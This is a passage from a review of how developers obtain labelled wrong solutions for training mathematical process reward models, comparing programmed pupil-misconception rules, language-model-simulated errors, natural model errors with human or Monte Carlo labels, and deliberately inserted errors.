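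MalAlgoLib, by Liu and colleagues, offers a more general remedy. It represents solving an equation as a path through a graph of 16 equation types. Each step turns the equation into a simpler type, and a misconception replaces one of the steps with a faulty one. In 2(3x + 4) = 20, for example, someone who multiplies only the first term in the bracket makes an error in the first step, writing 6x + 4 = 20. Someone who subtracts where they should divide correctly writes 6x + 8 = 20 and 6x = 12, but then writes x = 6 − 12 = −6. A solution can also contain several misconceptions, which is closer to the mixtures of bugs that researchers found in pupils' subtraction.

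Both libraries still produce short solutions, whereas the false cosine rule in the first section came in the middle of a longer, planned argument. To imitate that kind of error, a developer would have to embed malrules in multi-step problems that combine several topics.

### A million problems from 101 rules

A million problems is about 9,900 for each malrule, and many of those problems will differ only in their numbers. The experiments with MalAlgoLib suggest that returns diminish long before that. Language models reproduced one error, multiplying only the second term in a bracket, 90.2% of the time after 400 examples and 94.5% after 3,200.

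Research on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models as agents and measured how performance on new tasks depends on different kinds of variety in the training data. They fitted curves in which the reducible loss shrinks in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the amount of variety and a larger α means faster improvement. The exponent α was 0.07 for new content in an existing setting (such as another problem of the same kind), 0.28 for changes to the setting's structure (such as its tools or rules), and 0.44 for entirely new settings.

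Doubling the amount of new content (exponent 0.07) removes about 5% of the reducible loss, while doubling the number of new structures (exponent 0.28) removes about 18%. Halving that loss would take about 20,000 times as much new content but only 12 times as many new structures. He et al. claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values, and they did not train reward models. If the pattern carries over to them, putting new numbers in an old template is like adding new content, while adding new templates and malrules is closer to adding new structures.

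*RLVE* (2025) provides a similar comparison for reasoning. It trained four language models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each of which generates problems and checks the answers. Larger collections consistently improved performance on 50 environments the models had not seen. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from the number of environments.

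By this reasoning, 101 malrules and 498 templates are better measures of MalruleLib's variety than a million problems. The templates are also unevenly distributed. Multiplication and division have 50 templates for five malrules, while 24 malrules, including the borrowing rule, have only one each. Generating more problems takes little effort, but to add a malrule, someone has to find an error in the research literature and write a problem generator, two algorithms and tests for it.

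## The case for having language models write out misconceptions

Instead of programming each malrule, a developer could describe a misconception to a language model and ask it to solve a problem the way someone with that belief would. The error would still come from the catalogue, but the model would write the solution.

Having a language model write out misconceptions would remove the need for templates. MalruleLib can place √(a² + b²) = a + b only in problems someone has written a generator for. A language model could in principle make the same error halfway through a long geometry problem, in the style of the solutions the reward model will judge. It could also work from catalogues that nobody has turned into code. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, count 2,587 different misconceptions in the 1,857 questions that Eedi released for its competition, about 25 times the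 number of malrules in MalruleLib.

However, unlike a malrule program, which always carries out the faulty step, a language model may solve the problem correctly or make a different mistake. This is because the model has learned mostly from correct mathematics.

### Applying a misconception from its description

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with nine open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. They described a student's misconception to each model and prompted it to simulate that student by applying the misconception to a problem. On average, the models gave the malrule's answer to 32.3% of the problems. When asked to solve the same problems correctly, they succeeded on 65.7%. Llama-3.1-8B applied the misconception only 6.7% of the time, and the best model, a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 80 billion parameters, did so 53.9% of the time.

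All nine models tested in MalruleLib did better with a worked example that included the student's steps than with a description. The main test gave models a single mistake and required them to predict the student's next answer. On problems from a different template, they were right 40.5% of the time, or 46.5% if they also saw the student's steps. The exact gap between examples and descriptions is uncertain because this test could not include the 24 malrules that have only one template. Chen and colleagues did not test the two together, but a developer could easily put both in the prompt.

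They suggest two reasons for the poor results. First, a description leaves out details that a procedure needs. Words like "distribute" and "cancel" don't specify which terms to change, whereas a worked example does. Second, the models' training data has few texts in which the desired output consistently follows a wrong procedure, and training models to be helpful encourages them to correct misconceptions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not distinguish between them. It also counted every answer other than the malrule's as a failure, so the failures include correct solutions, arithmetic slips and unrelated errors.

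Newer models seem much better at adopting a misconception when told to. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about short Python programs, two for each of 30 documented misconceptions, such as the belief that Python evaluates the right side of an "and" even when the left side is false. When told which misconception to adopt, Claude Opus 5 picked the matching answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%. Qwen3-coder, a model specialised in programming, picked it only 45.0% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.3% of the questions. Its reasoning often began with the misconception but then shifted to trying to solve the problem. A general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size scored 86.7%, so heavy training on correct code may make the task harder.

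But choosing an option is much easier than writing a faulty solution. Half of the questions were true-or-false, so a model could match the misconception on those just by answering wrongly. The results show that current models will follow an error when told to, but they provide little evidence about the steps those models would write.

### Working backwards from a wrong answer

Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, did look at written solutions. Their pipeline takes a word problem and a known wrong answer and generates several solutions that reach that answer through different mistakes. The wrong answers come from MathDial, so they are mostly GPT-3.5's mistakes rather than children's.

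Claude Sonnet 4 first writes 12 solutions to each problem as a confident seventh-grader. The prompt requires it to choose one plausible mistake before writing, commit to it from the first sentence, and keep each calculation correct. The solution must be three to five sentences long, end on the target answer, and avoid words such as "wait" or "actually", which often introduce a correction. If no single plausible mistake leads to the target, the model can reply that the target is unreachable. It seems to have almost never done so, since the pipeline produced 26,584 of the 26,640 solutions possible from 12 attempts at each of 2,220 problems.

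Ikram and colleagues then run a test they call forward consistency. They remove the last line or two of a solution, which reveal the answer, and have another model continue from there. If the continuation reaches the target answer, the error is probably in the working and not just in the final line.

This test needs a model that will continue a wrong solution without correcting it, and such models proved hard to find. Ikram and colleagues tried 11 models on 587 student solutions from MathDial, instructing them to preserve every mistake. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for prompts without examples. The last model is a small one they trained for the task.

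| Model continuing the solution | Reached the student's wrong answer | Reached the correct answer | Reached another answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.4 | 32.9 | 26.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 49.9 | 17.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for the task | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the error in about 70% of cases, even though it only had to complete the end of the solution and was instructed not to make corrections. Adding five examples to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b to 61.7% but left Opus 4.6 at 25.7%. The pipeline therefore uses the small Llama model.

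The model gpt-oss-120b also acts as a realism judge, scoring each solution from 1 to 5 for how typical its mistake is of a seventh-grader. It must give a 1 to any solution that contains broken arithmetic, or that solves the problem correctly and then forces the wrong answer, a fault Ikram and colleagues call "correct-then-fudge". Solutions that score at least 3 and pass the forward-consistency test go on to a final stage, where the same model groups them by misconception and keeps one from each group.

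One of the rejected solutions shows what the judge looks for. Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The correct answer is 10 and the target is 4. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, in essence:

1. x − 3 + 5 = 12
2. x + 2 = 12
3. x = 10
4. Since she used 3 of her original spoons, the package had 10 − 6 = 4.

The first three lines solve the problem. The 6 in the last line has no basis and serves only to get from 10 to 4. In another rejected solution, the model correctly worked out 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, wrote "Wait, that's not right" despite the ban on that word, and replaced it with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, although 12 × 3 ÷ 2 is also 18.

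Of the 26,584 solutions, 67.3% got the top realism score and 23.8% got the lowest. Only 42.9% led back to the intended answer. After applying both filters and removing duplicates, 3,453 solutions (13%) remained, covering 1,848 of the 2,220 problems. Just over half of these problems kept at least two different mistakes. That variety is useful for training because a reward model can learn about several faulty steps from one wrong answer.

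The 42.9% is probably too low. The small Llama model recovered only 70.2% of the answers to the MathDial solutions, so it must also reject some good solutions by Claude. If it rejected good solutions at the same rate and never accepted a bad one, about 61% of Claude's solutions would be good.

But some bad solutions pass every filter. In one problem, Jason has 90 miles left to drive in an hour, so he needs to average 90 miles per hour. One solution calculates 90 but answers 60, because that is how fast he was driving before. Another calculates the correct number of bracelets, 11, and then doubles it for no reason. These are two of only eight surviving solutions that Ikram and colleagues print, and no teacher checked the rest, so the released set could contain many more bad ones.

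The pipeline also starts from a wrong answer and lets the model choose the mistake, whereas the hybrid would start from a catalogued misconception. Eedi's tagged distractors could supply both the wrong answer and the misconception. For a new problem without distractors, a developer would know the misconception but not the answer it should lead to, so they would have no expected answer to compare a continuation with.

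### Checking the misconception against the answer

Ross and Andreas have a method for problems where neither is known. MISTAKE, as they call it, relies on cycle consistency, which means going from an answer to a misconception and back again to see whether the answer survives. It has four steps:

1. A language model proposes three wrong answers to a question.
2. For each one, a second model infers a misconception that could explain it.
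3. A third model answers the question as a student with that misconception, writing out the reasoning.
4. If this answer matches the original wrong answer, the example gets extra weight in training. If it is the correct answer, the method discards the example.

Suppose the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, and the proposed wrong answer is 17. The inferred misconception might be that the range is the largest number in the list. A student who believes this would answer 17, which matches the proposed answer, so the misconception passes the check. If the proposed answer is 2 and the inferred misconception is only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, the simulated student might answer 12 instead, because the description is too vague to reproduce the error. The check can therefore identify catalogue entries that need rewording before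 a model can apply them.

All three models start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Ross and Andreas train the second and third on the generated examples, use them to generate new ones, and repeat this for four rounds. The training uses no human-written errors. They then test the models on Eedi's questions, for which experts had written the wrong answers and labelled the misconceptions.

The gains were modest. Given an expert's description of a misconception, the student model picked the matching answer 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. The score for inferring the misconception from an answer rose from 0.178 to 0.204, on a scale where 1 means that the right description always ranks first. The wrong answers themselves improved most. Of the wrong answers that the original Llama model proposed, 22.6% matched a distractor written by an expert, compared with 37.1% of those that came through the full cycle.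 The filter also helped larger models without any training, raising GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 49.0%. An unmatched answer may still be realistic, since experts wrote only three distractors for each question and pupils make other mistakes.

MISTAKE compares only final answers, though. A simulated student that solves the problem correctly and then switches to 17 passes the cycle check just as well as one that treats the range as the largest number. The student model also chooses from a list of options that includes the original wrong answer, so it can steer its reasoning toward that answer. Using the method to train a process reward model (PRM) would require an additional check on the steps.

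### Simulated students in conversation

Research on simulated students for tutoring gives a further reason for doubt. Do and colleagues tested whether seven open models would hold on to a mistake. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer and then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only stated that the answer was wrong. A realistic student should mostly be persuaded by the targeted kind. With F for the share of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer, they define a selective flip score:

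SFS = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A student who always switched after targeted feedback and never after misaligned or generic feedback would score 1. On MalruleLib problems, gpt-oss-120b switched after 96% of targeted, 94% of misaligned and 93% of generic feedback, for a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 with either prompt that Do and colleagues tried, and the models that were best at solving the problems tended to score lowest. They apparently treated any feedback as a reason to solve the problem again.

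The models' tendency to give up a misconception when challenged matters less to a developer who needs only one written solution, because no feedback follows. In one variant, the models explained their wrong answer before getting any feedback, and a judge model rated the stronger models' explanations as coherent and consistent with the misconception. These models could evidently write a faulty argument, even though they later gave it up. Revising drafts is riskier, because the error may disappear if a second model comments on the solution or the first model is asked to improve it.

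*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict a pupil's next message in conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils on Eedi's platform. When the real pupil made an error, prompted models made the same one only 1–3% of the time, and models trained on such conversations did so 5–8% of the time. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 2% to 19% when it also received a summary of the pupil's behaviour throughout the conversation, including those errors.

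The low scores are not a serious objection, because predicting one child's next mistake is far harder than anything a reward model's training data requires. The effect of the summary is more relevant, because it suggests that a model is poor at guessing a pupil's mistakes unaided but does considerably better when given information about the error, which a catalogue could provide.

In the other studies too, stronger models tend to apply a misconception better when the prompt names it. In the tests by Ross and Andreas, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the intended wrong answer 40.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.3%, and Yeltekin found the highest scores among the newest models. When the prompt contains a wrong answer or faulty working but does not name the misconception, as in the tests by Ikram and colleagues and by Do and colleagues, strong models often correct the error. No experiment has varied only whether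 the misconception is named, and the tasks differ in other ways. Still, the pattern is a reason to expect better results from the hybrid than the 70% repair rate of Claude Opus 4.6 would suggest.

### Training a model to make the error

If prompting isn't reliable enough, a developer could fine-tune the writer, that is, train it further on examples of the errors. Do and colleagues did this with demonstrations of students who change their answers only in response to targeted feedback. The selective flip score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 0.56 on MalruleLib problems and 0.25 on Eedi's questions. Much of the improvement carried over when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

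Liu and colleagues' experiments on linear equations show that a language model would need many examples of each misconception to write it out reliably. With 80 examples of each of ten misconceptions, models reproduced only one of the ten at least 90% of the time. Otero and colleagues' list has far fewer examples per misconception, and Eedi's released questions have fewer than two, so neither is enough to train a model directly. Malrule programs can generate hundreds, but the hybrid would then depend on the programming work it was supposed to avoid.

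In the same experiments, accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98% as the number of examples of each misconception increased. Liu and colleagues think the contrast between different errors helps the models separate right from wrong reasoning. If so, a reward model might also benefit from seeing many misconceptions together, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

It is not yet known whether a fine-tuned writer can apply a misconception to types of problem it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 16 types of equation. The hybrid is appealing because it could cover problems that have no template, but it would not do so if the writer needed examples from every type of problem.

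### What the failures do to step labels

Most of these failures would do little harm when training an outcome reward model. The negatives only have to be wrong, and comparing their final answers with the correct one removes any solutions that the writer has repaired. The spoons solution is a valid negative for this purpose, though probably an easy one.

For a process reward model, the developer also needs to know where the first error is. The simplest policy is to assume the writer followed its instructions and mark the first step where the misconception applies. The table shows when this works.

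| What the writer does | Final answer | First error | Result of marking the planned step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries out the misconception | Intended wrong answer | Planned step | Correct label |
| Ignores the misconception | Correct | None | A true step counts as wrong |
| Makes the error, then repairs it | Correct | Planned step | Correct label |
| Solves the problem, then forces the answer | Intended wrong answer | Near the end | A true step counts as wrong |
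| Makes a different mistake | Usually another wrong answer | Unknown | Probably the wrong step |

Checking the final answer filters out solutions in which the writer ignored the misconception, but it also discards those in which the writer made the error and then repaired it. Such repairs are common. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them within the same response, sometimes without acknowledging them. An unacknowledged repair leaves a false line and then true lines that don't follow from it. Stopping the labels at the first error avoids penalizing the repair, whereas marking every later line as wrong would penalize it.

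Forcing the answer is the more harmful failure because the final answer still matches the plan. If Julia's misconception were supposed to affect the equation in line 1, a developer who trusted the plan would label a correct equation as wrong and leave 10 − 6 = 4 unlabeled. If a PRM gave the equation a 0.9 probability of being correct, its loss on that step would be 2.30 instead of 0.11, and training would sharply lower the score of a correct step.

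Selecting hard negatives makes this worse. Suppose a fraction ε of the steps labelled wrong are actually correct, and the PRM accepts a share c of correct steps and a share w of wrong ones. If the developer keeps only the steps that the PRM accepts despite their negative label, the mislabelled share becomes

εc / (εc + (1 − ε)w).

With ε = 0.1, c = 0.95 and w = 0.2, the mislabelled share rises from 10% to about 35%. As the PRM gets better at catching real errors, w falls and a larger share of its apparent hard negatives are mislabelled. Malrule programs have faults too, but someone can find and fix a faulty template once, whereas a language model can fail differently on each solution.

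Filters reduce ε, but they may also remove some of the solutions that would have been most useful as hard negatives. Ikram and colleagues note that a good solution may fail the forward-consistency test because its error is too subtle or comes too early. A second model that has to find the first error independently would also tend to miss subtle ones.

A developer could measure these losses before relying on the hybrid by having a language model write out MalruleLib's misconceptions on the library's own problems and comparing the results with the programs' solutions. This would show how often the model puts the error in the right place and which of its correct attempts the filters reject. The model could still fail more often on problems without a template, so the developer would need to check a sample of those by hand.

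## The case for using the errors models make on their own

Some researchers think developers should train and test reward models on the errors language models make on their own, because a reward model's job is to judge solutions that language models write. An error that comes from a child, or that someone plants in a correct solution, may look unlike anything a language model would produce, so training a reward model to spot it could be wasted effort.

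Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a benchmark on this principle. They inserted no errors and edited no solutions, because they wanted to approximate the solutions a verifier (any model that checks solutions) is used on in practice. They object to PRMBench because a language model inserted the errors in it, and they suggest, without testing it, that such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

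### Errors from frontier models

The problems in Hard2Verify come from ten recent olympiad-level competitions, and most ask for a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to each of the 80 problems. After Pandit and colleagues removed unsuitable responses, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics, judged every step, and reviewers checked their work in three rounds. The annotators marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

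The team then tested 29 verifiers. One task was to find the first error, scored with the same F1 measure as the older benchmark ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM on ProcessBench, got less than half its ProcessBench score on this task. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
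| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted to check | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 on this task and 85.8 on judging every step. The weaker language models failed by marking nearly every step correct, whether or not it was.

These results reflect poorly on existing PRMs, but they don't show that natural errors are a better test than artificial ones, because the errors in ProcessBench are natural too. Hard2Verify has harder problems, longer solutions and a stricter standard of justification, and any of these could explain part of the drop in performance.

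Better evidence comes from comparing errors made by different models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems, along with questions in other subjects. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong solution, the less often the verifiers rejected it. The difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong solutions. Pandit and colleagues saw the same pattern. When their three generators acted as verifiers, all three found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch. A reward model that does well on a weak model's errors may therefore miss a strong model's. However, neither team trained a reward model on one kind of error and tested it on the other.

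### Paying people to find the errors

Errors that models make on their own come without labels, so a person or a program has to find them. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of solutions by a GPT-4 model as positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards its method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

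Almost all of these solutions came from ten rounds of the selection for "convincing wrong answers" described earlier. The current PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so the procedure found hard negatives without anyone guessing what would fool the model. A developer could screen malrule solutions the same way, but 101 malrules offer a fixed set of mistakes, whereas a generator can keep producing new ones. However, the selection misses solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

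Zheng and colleagues included such solutions in ProcessBench. They took problems from four public test sets and collected solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. Half of the solutions they kept have a correct final answer. The models broke their work into steps in very different ways, so the team had another model redo the line breaks. They removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

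Three experts then looked for the first error in each solution, this time with a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three agreed. Among the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems that made it into the benchmark, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts never reached agreement on them. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the subtlest errors.

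Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to flag the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training went on, the number of flags before the experts' chosen step rose from 158 to 379. The developers suspect the difference in convention is responsible, but they have not audited those flags. No one designed a natural error, so no one can settle where it begins, as the author of a malrule program can for its faulty line.

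Human labeling also takes a lot of time. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, labeling as many solutions as PRM800K has would take nearly 190,000 hours.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the labellers with Monte Carlo estimation, the roll-out method mentioned earlier. A language model (the completer) continues the solution N times from each step. If k of these continuations reach the known correct answer, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

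The false cosine rule from the first section shows how this can go wrong. The false step turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). Suppose the completer continues from there eight times, and seven continuations reach the wrong answer, 28. The eighth starts again after a sign check shows that cos 208° is negative and cos(−28°) is positive, and it reaches 152. The soft label is then 0.125, which is low, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. Training on the hard label would teach the PRM to score the false rule as correct.

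If each continuation succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of a positive hard label is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.1 and N = 8, the wrong step has a 57% chance of passing. A correct step in an olympiad problem could have the same r, because the completer usually fails later on, and it would then get a negative label 43% of the time. The method cannot distinguish the two steps. Sampling 32 continuations raises the chance of passing to 97% for both, which helps the correct step but makes the wrong step's label less accurate.

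In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Across seven completers, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. A larger completer did not help. A general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with people on 63.1% of steps, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion agreed on 65.5%. Better models solve more problems from a correct step, but they also recover more often from a wrong one.

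Label noise may be lower elsewhere. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on finding software bugs, human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels (10.2%). But they were reviewing existing labels, and may have kept doubtful ones that they would not have chosen themselves.

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published the first large comparison of labelling methods in January 2025. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation with eight continuations per step and once by asking the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. The table shows the three models' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

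| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on grade-school problems, where a continuation from a correct step nearly always succeeds. On harder problems, the PRM trained on them often missed real errors and also flagged correct solutions. It flagged more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps had received negative labels. Human labels, from PRM800K, did best overall with less than a third of the data, even though they cover only MATH problems. This comparison is less controlled than the other two because PRM800K differs in its problems and solutions as well as its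 labels.

*Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that its labels are noisy but reports that a PRM trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K. In the Qwen team's tests, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data averaged only 28.9 on ProcessBench. Earlier work had mostly judged PRMs by best-of-N selection, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. By that measure, PRMs trained on the different datasets scored almost the same, with average accuracies between 64.3% and 65.9% when choosing among eight answers. All scored below a majority vote among those answers.

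### Cleaning up the labels

The Qwen team addressed this with consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

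Agreement helps because two imperfect methods seldom make the same mistake by chance. Suppose the Monte Carlo label for a step is right 65% of the time and the judge 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 52% of steps and both wrong on 7%, so only about 12% of the labels they agree on are wrong. In practice, the mistakes are probably not independent, because the judge can miss a subtle error that the completer also recovers from easily.

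Zhang and colleagues trained their final models on 1.5 million solutions filtered from three million. The resulting PRMs scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, as shown in the first table. They were also better at finding the flawed step in solutions that reach a correct answer. The larger one located the error in 58.1% of these solutions, compared with 3.8% for a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

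However, the filter is likely to discard difficult errors most often, and those are the ones a developer most wants. On ProcessBench, the judge located only 36.6% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions. If the judge misses errors in the training data at a similar rate, the filter will discard most of the difficult ones.

Xie, Xu and colleagues instead correct the labels. A language model reads each successful continuation and discounts it if it reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step being labelled. This raised agreement with the human labels to at most 71%. They then train a PRM and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They repeat this with smaller thresholds. With 128,000 solutions, the ProcessBench average rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second.

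In one example, a solution factorizes 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The PRMs trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6 and 35.8.

The second correction can work against the search for hard negatives, because their correct label of 0 is far from the PRM's score. If the PRM scored such a step at 0.8, the procedure would change its label from 0 to 0.8. The overall gain suggests that wrong labels outnumbered true hard negatives in this data, but that could change once the labels are cleaner. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that, in problems that combine text and images, steps with a positive label but very few successful continuations behave like mislabelled negatives. A more targeted rule could therefore be to leave those steps out.

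Formal proof checkers could avoid the guesswork, but translating steps into a formal language introduces new errors. *LeanPRM* translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One solution correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation cited the library theorem for this fact in a form that Lean did not accept, so the step was classified as a misapplied theorem.

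### Errors without a known cause

A label on a natural error shows where the error is but not the belief or habit behind it. Zheng and colleagues did not ask their experts for the type of error because they considered such categories intractable. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, shows that annotators can at least assign broad types. Three people marked the first error in each solution and classified it, and the benchmark keeps only majority verdicts. About 65% of the errors were labelled "logical", which is too vague to help anyone produce more errors of the same kind.

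Language models can give finer descriptions. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models describe the defects in other models' solutions, then sorted the descriptions into 56 types. On a second attempt at competition problems, Nemotron 3 Super got 76.2% right when it saw the description of its error and 71.2% when it saw only the error's position. The descriptions must therefore contain some useful information, though nobody checked their accuracy directly. The most common type for this model was "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise", which again doesn't explain where the premise came from.

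Defenders of natural errors can point out that training a PRM requires only labels showing which step is wrong, but the cause of the error matters for testing. If a PRM catches the false cosine rule once, a developer who knows the rule can check whether the PRM also catches it with other angles. With natural errors, the developer would first have to infer the rule. This is easier with models than with pupils, because the developer can give a model any number of similar problems and see whether the error recurs.

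### Few mistakes on easy problems

Strong models rarely fail at school mathematics. In tests by Xie, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024, solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems. At that rate, it takes about 18,000 solutions to collect 1,000 wrong ones, and many of those will be repeated failures on the same few problems. Sampling takes little enough compute to make this possible, and weaker models make mistakes more often. But Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' errors are the easiest to detect.

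A reward model may also have little need for practice on mistakes its generator rarely makes. The best answer to this objection is that elementary errors also occur inside harder work, where they are less conspicuous. The solutions models write to hard problems already contain some of these errors. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron 3 Super write 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition, and their panel found at least one defect in 877 of them. But a developer who relies on such solutions can't choose which elementary errors turn up, or make sure that a particular one appears often enough for a reward model to learn from. A later section discusses how many of these errors match pupils' misconceptions.

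### Collections that age

A set of natural errors records what particular models got wrong at a particular time. All the solutions in PRM800K come from a single 2023 GPT-4 model, and newer models have since replaced the three that wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify. If stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, an old collection will gradually become too easy for both training and testing.

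Wang and colleagues already consider two of ProcessBench's four parts effectively saturated. Its problems have also been public for years, so a verifier may have memorized the solutions. Hard2Verify has held up better by one measure. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on judging every step with the benchmark's original prompt, no better than GPT-5 the year before. But three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b reached 82.3 by discussing their verdicts, up from between 67 and 70 when each worked alone.

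In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution in Hard2Verify and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the errors but produced more false alarms.

When a set of model errors becomes outdated, researchers can collect new ones from newer models at no extra effort. Labelling also takes less human work as models improve, since a panel of open models can now do much of the checking that took Hard2Verify's annotators hundreds of hours. People would still have to check a sample, because errors that the whole panel misses would otherwise enter the data as correct steps.

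Some natural errors come with labels. Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 known errors in research-level proofs from 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction. They built a second set of 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs from expert referees' reports. Both sets are far too small to train a reward model, and the first contains mostly professional mathematicians' mistakes, which may differ from a model's as much as a child's do.

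## The case for manufacturing errors by editing or adversarial training

Developers who cannot find enough labelled errors can make their own. They can change a step in a correct solution to make it wrong, so they know where the error is without paying anyone to find it. They can also train a language model to write mistakes that a reward model will accept. They can use either method at any level where they have reliable solutions or answers to problems, including olympiad mathematics, which the catalogues of pupils' errors do not cover.

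### Inserting errors by type

Researchers usually edit a solution by asking a language model to insert a particular type of error. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) uses six types adapted from research on hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements by language models.

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Context inconsistency | The question says you gave away 2 apples, and the step uses 3 |
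| Logical inconsistency | One step gives a week 7 days, and the next multiplies by 6 |
| Instruction inconsistency | The question asks for a fraction, and the step answers 0.25 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | A mile is 1.5 kilometres |
| Fabrication | The step cites "Euler's Third Theorem", which does not exist |

A language model first checks whether a step of a correct solution has what a given type of error requires. A calculation error, for example, requires a calculation, and a context inconsistency requires a step that uses information from the question. Llama-3-70B then writes a wrong next step, using the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions for that error type and two demonstrations. Li and colleagues started with 700 training problems each from GSM8K and MATH and made 12,000 examples for each dataset.

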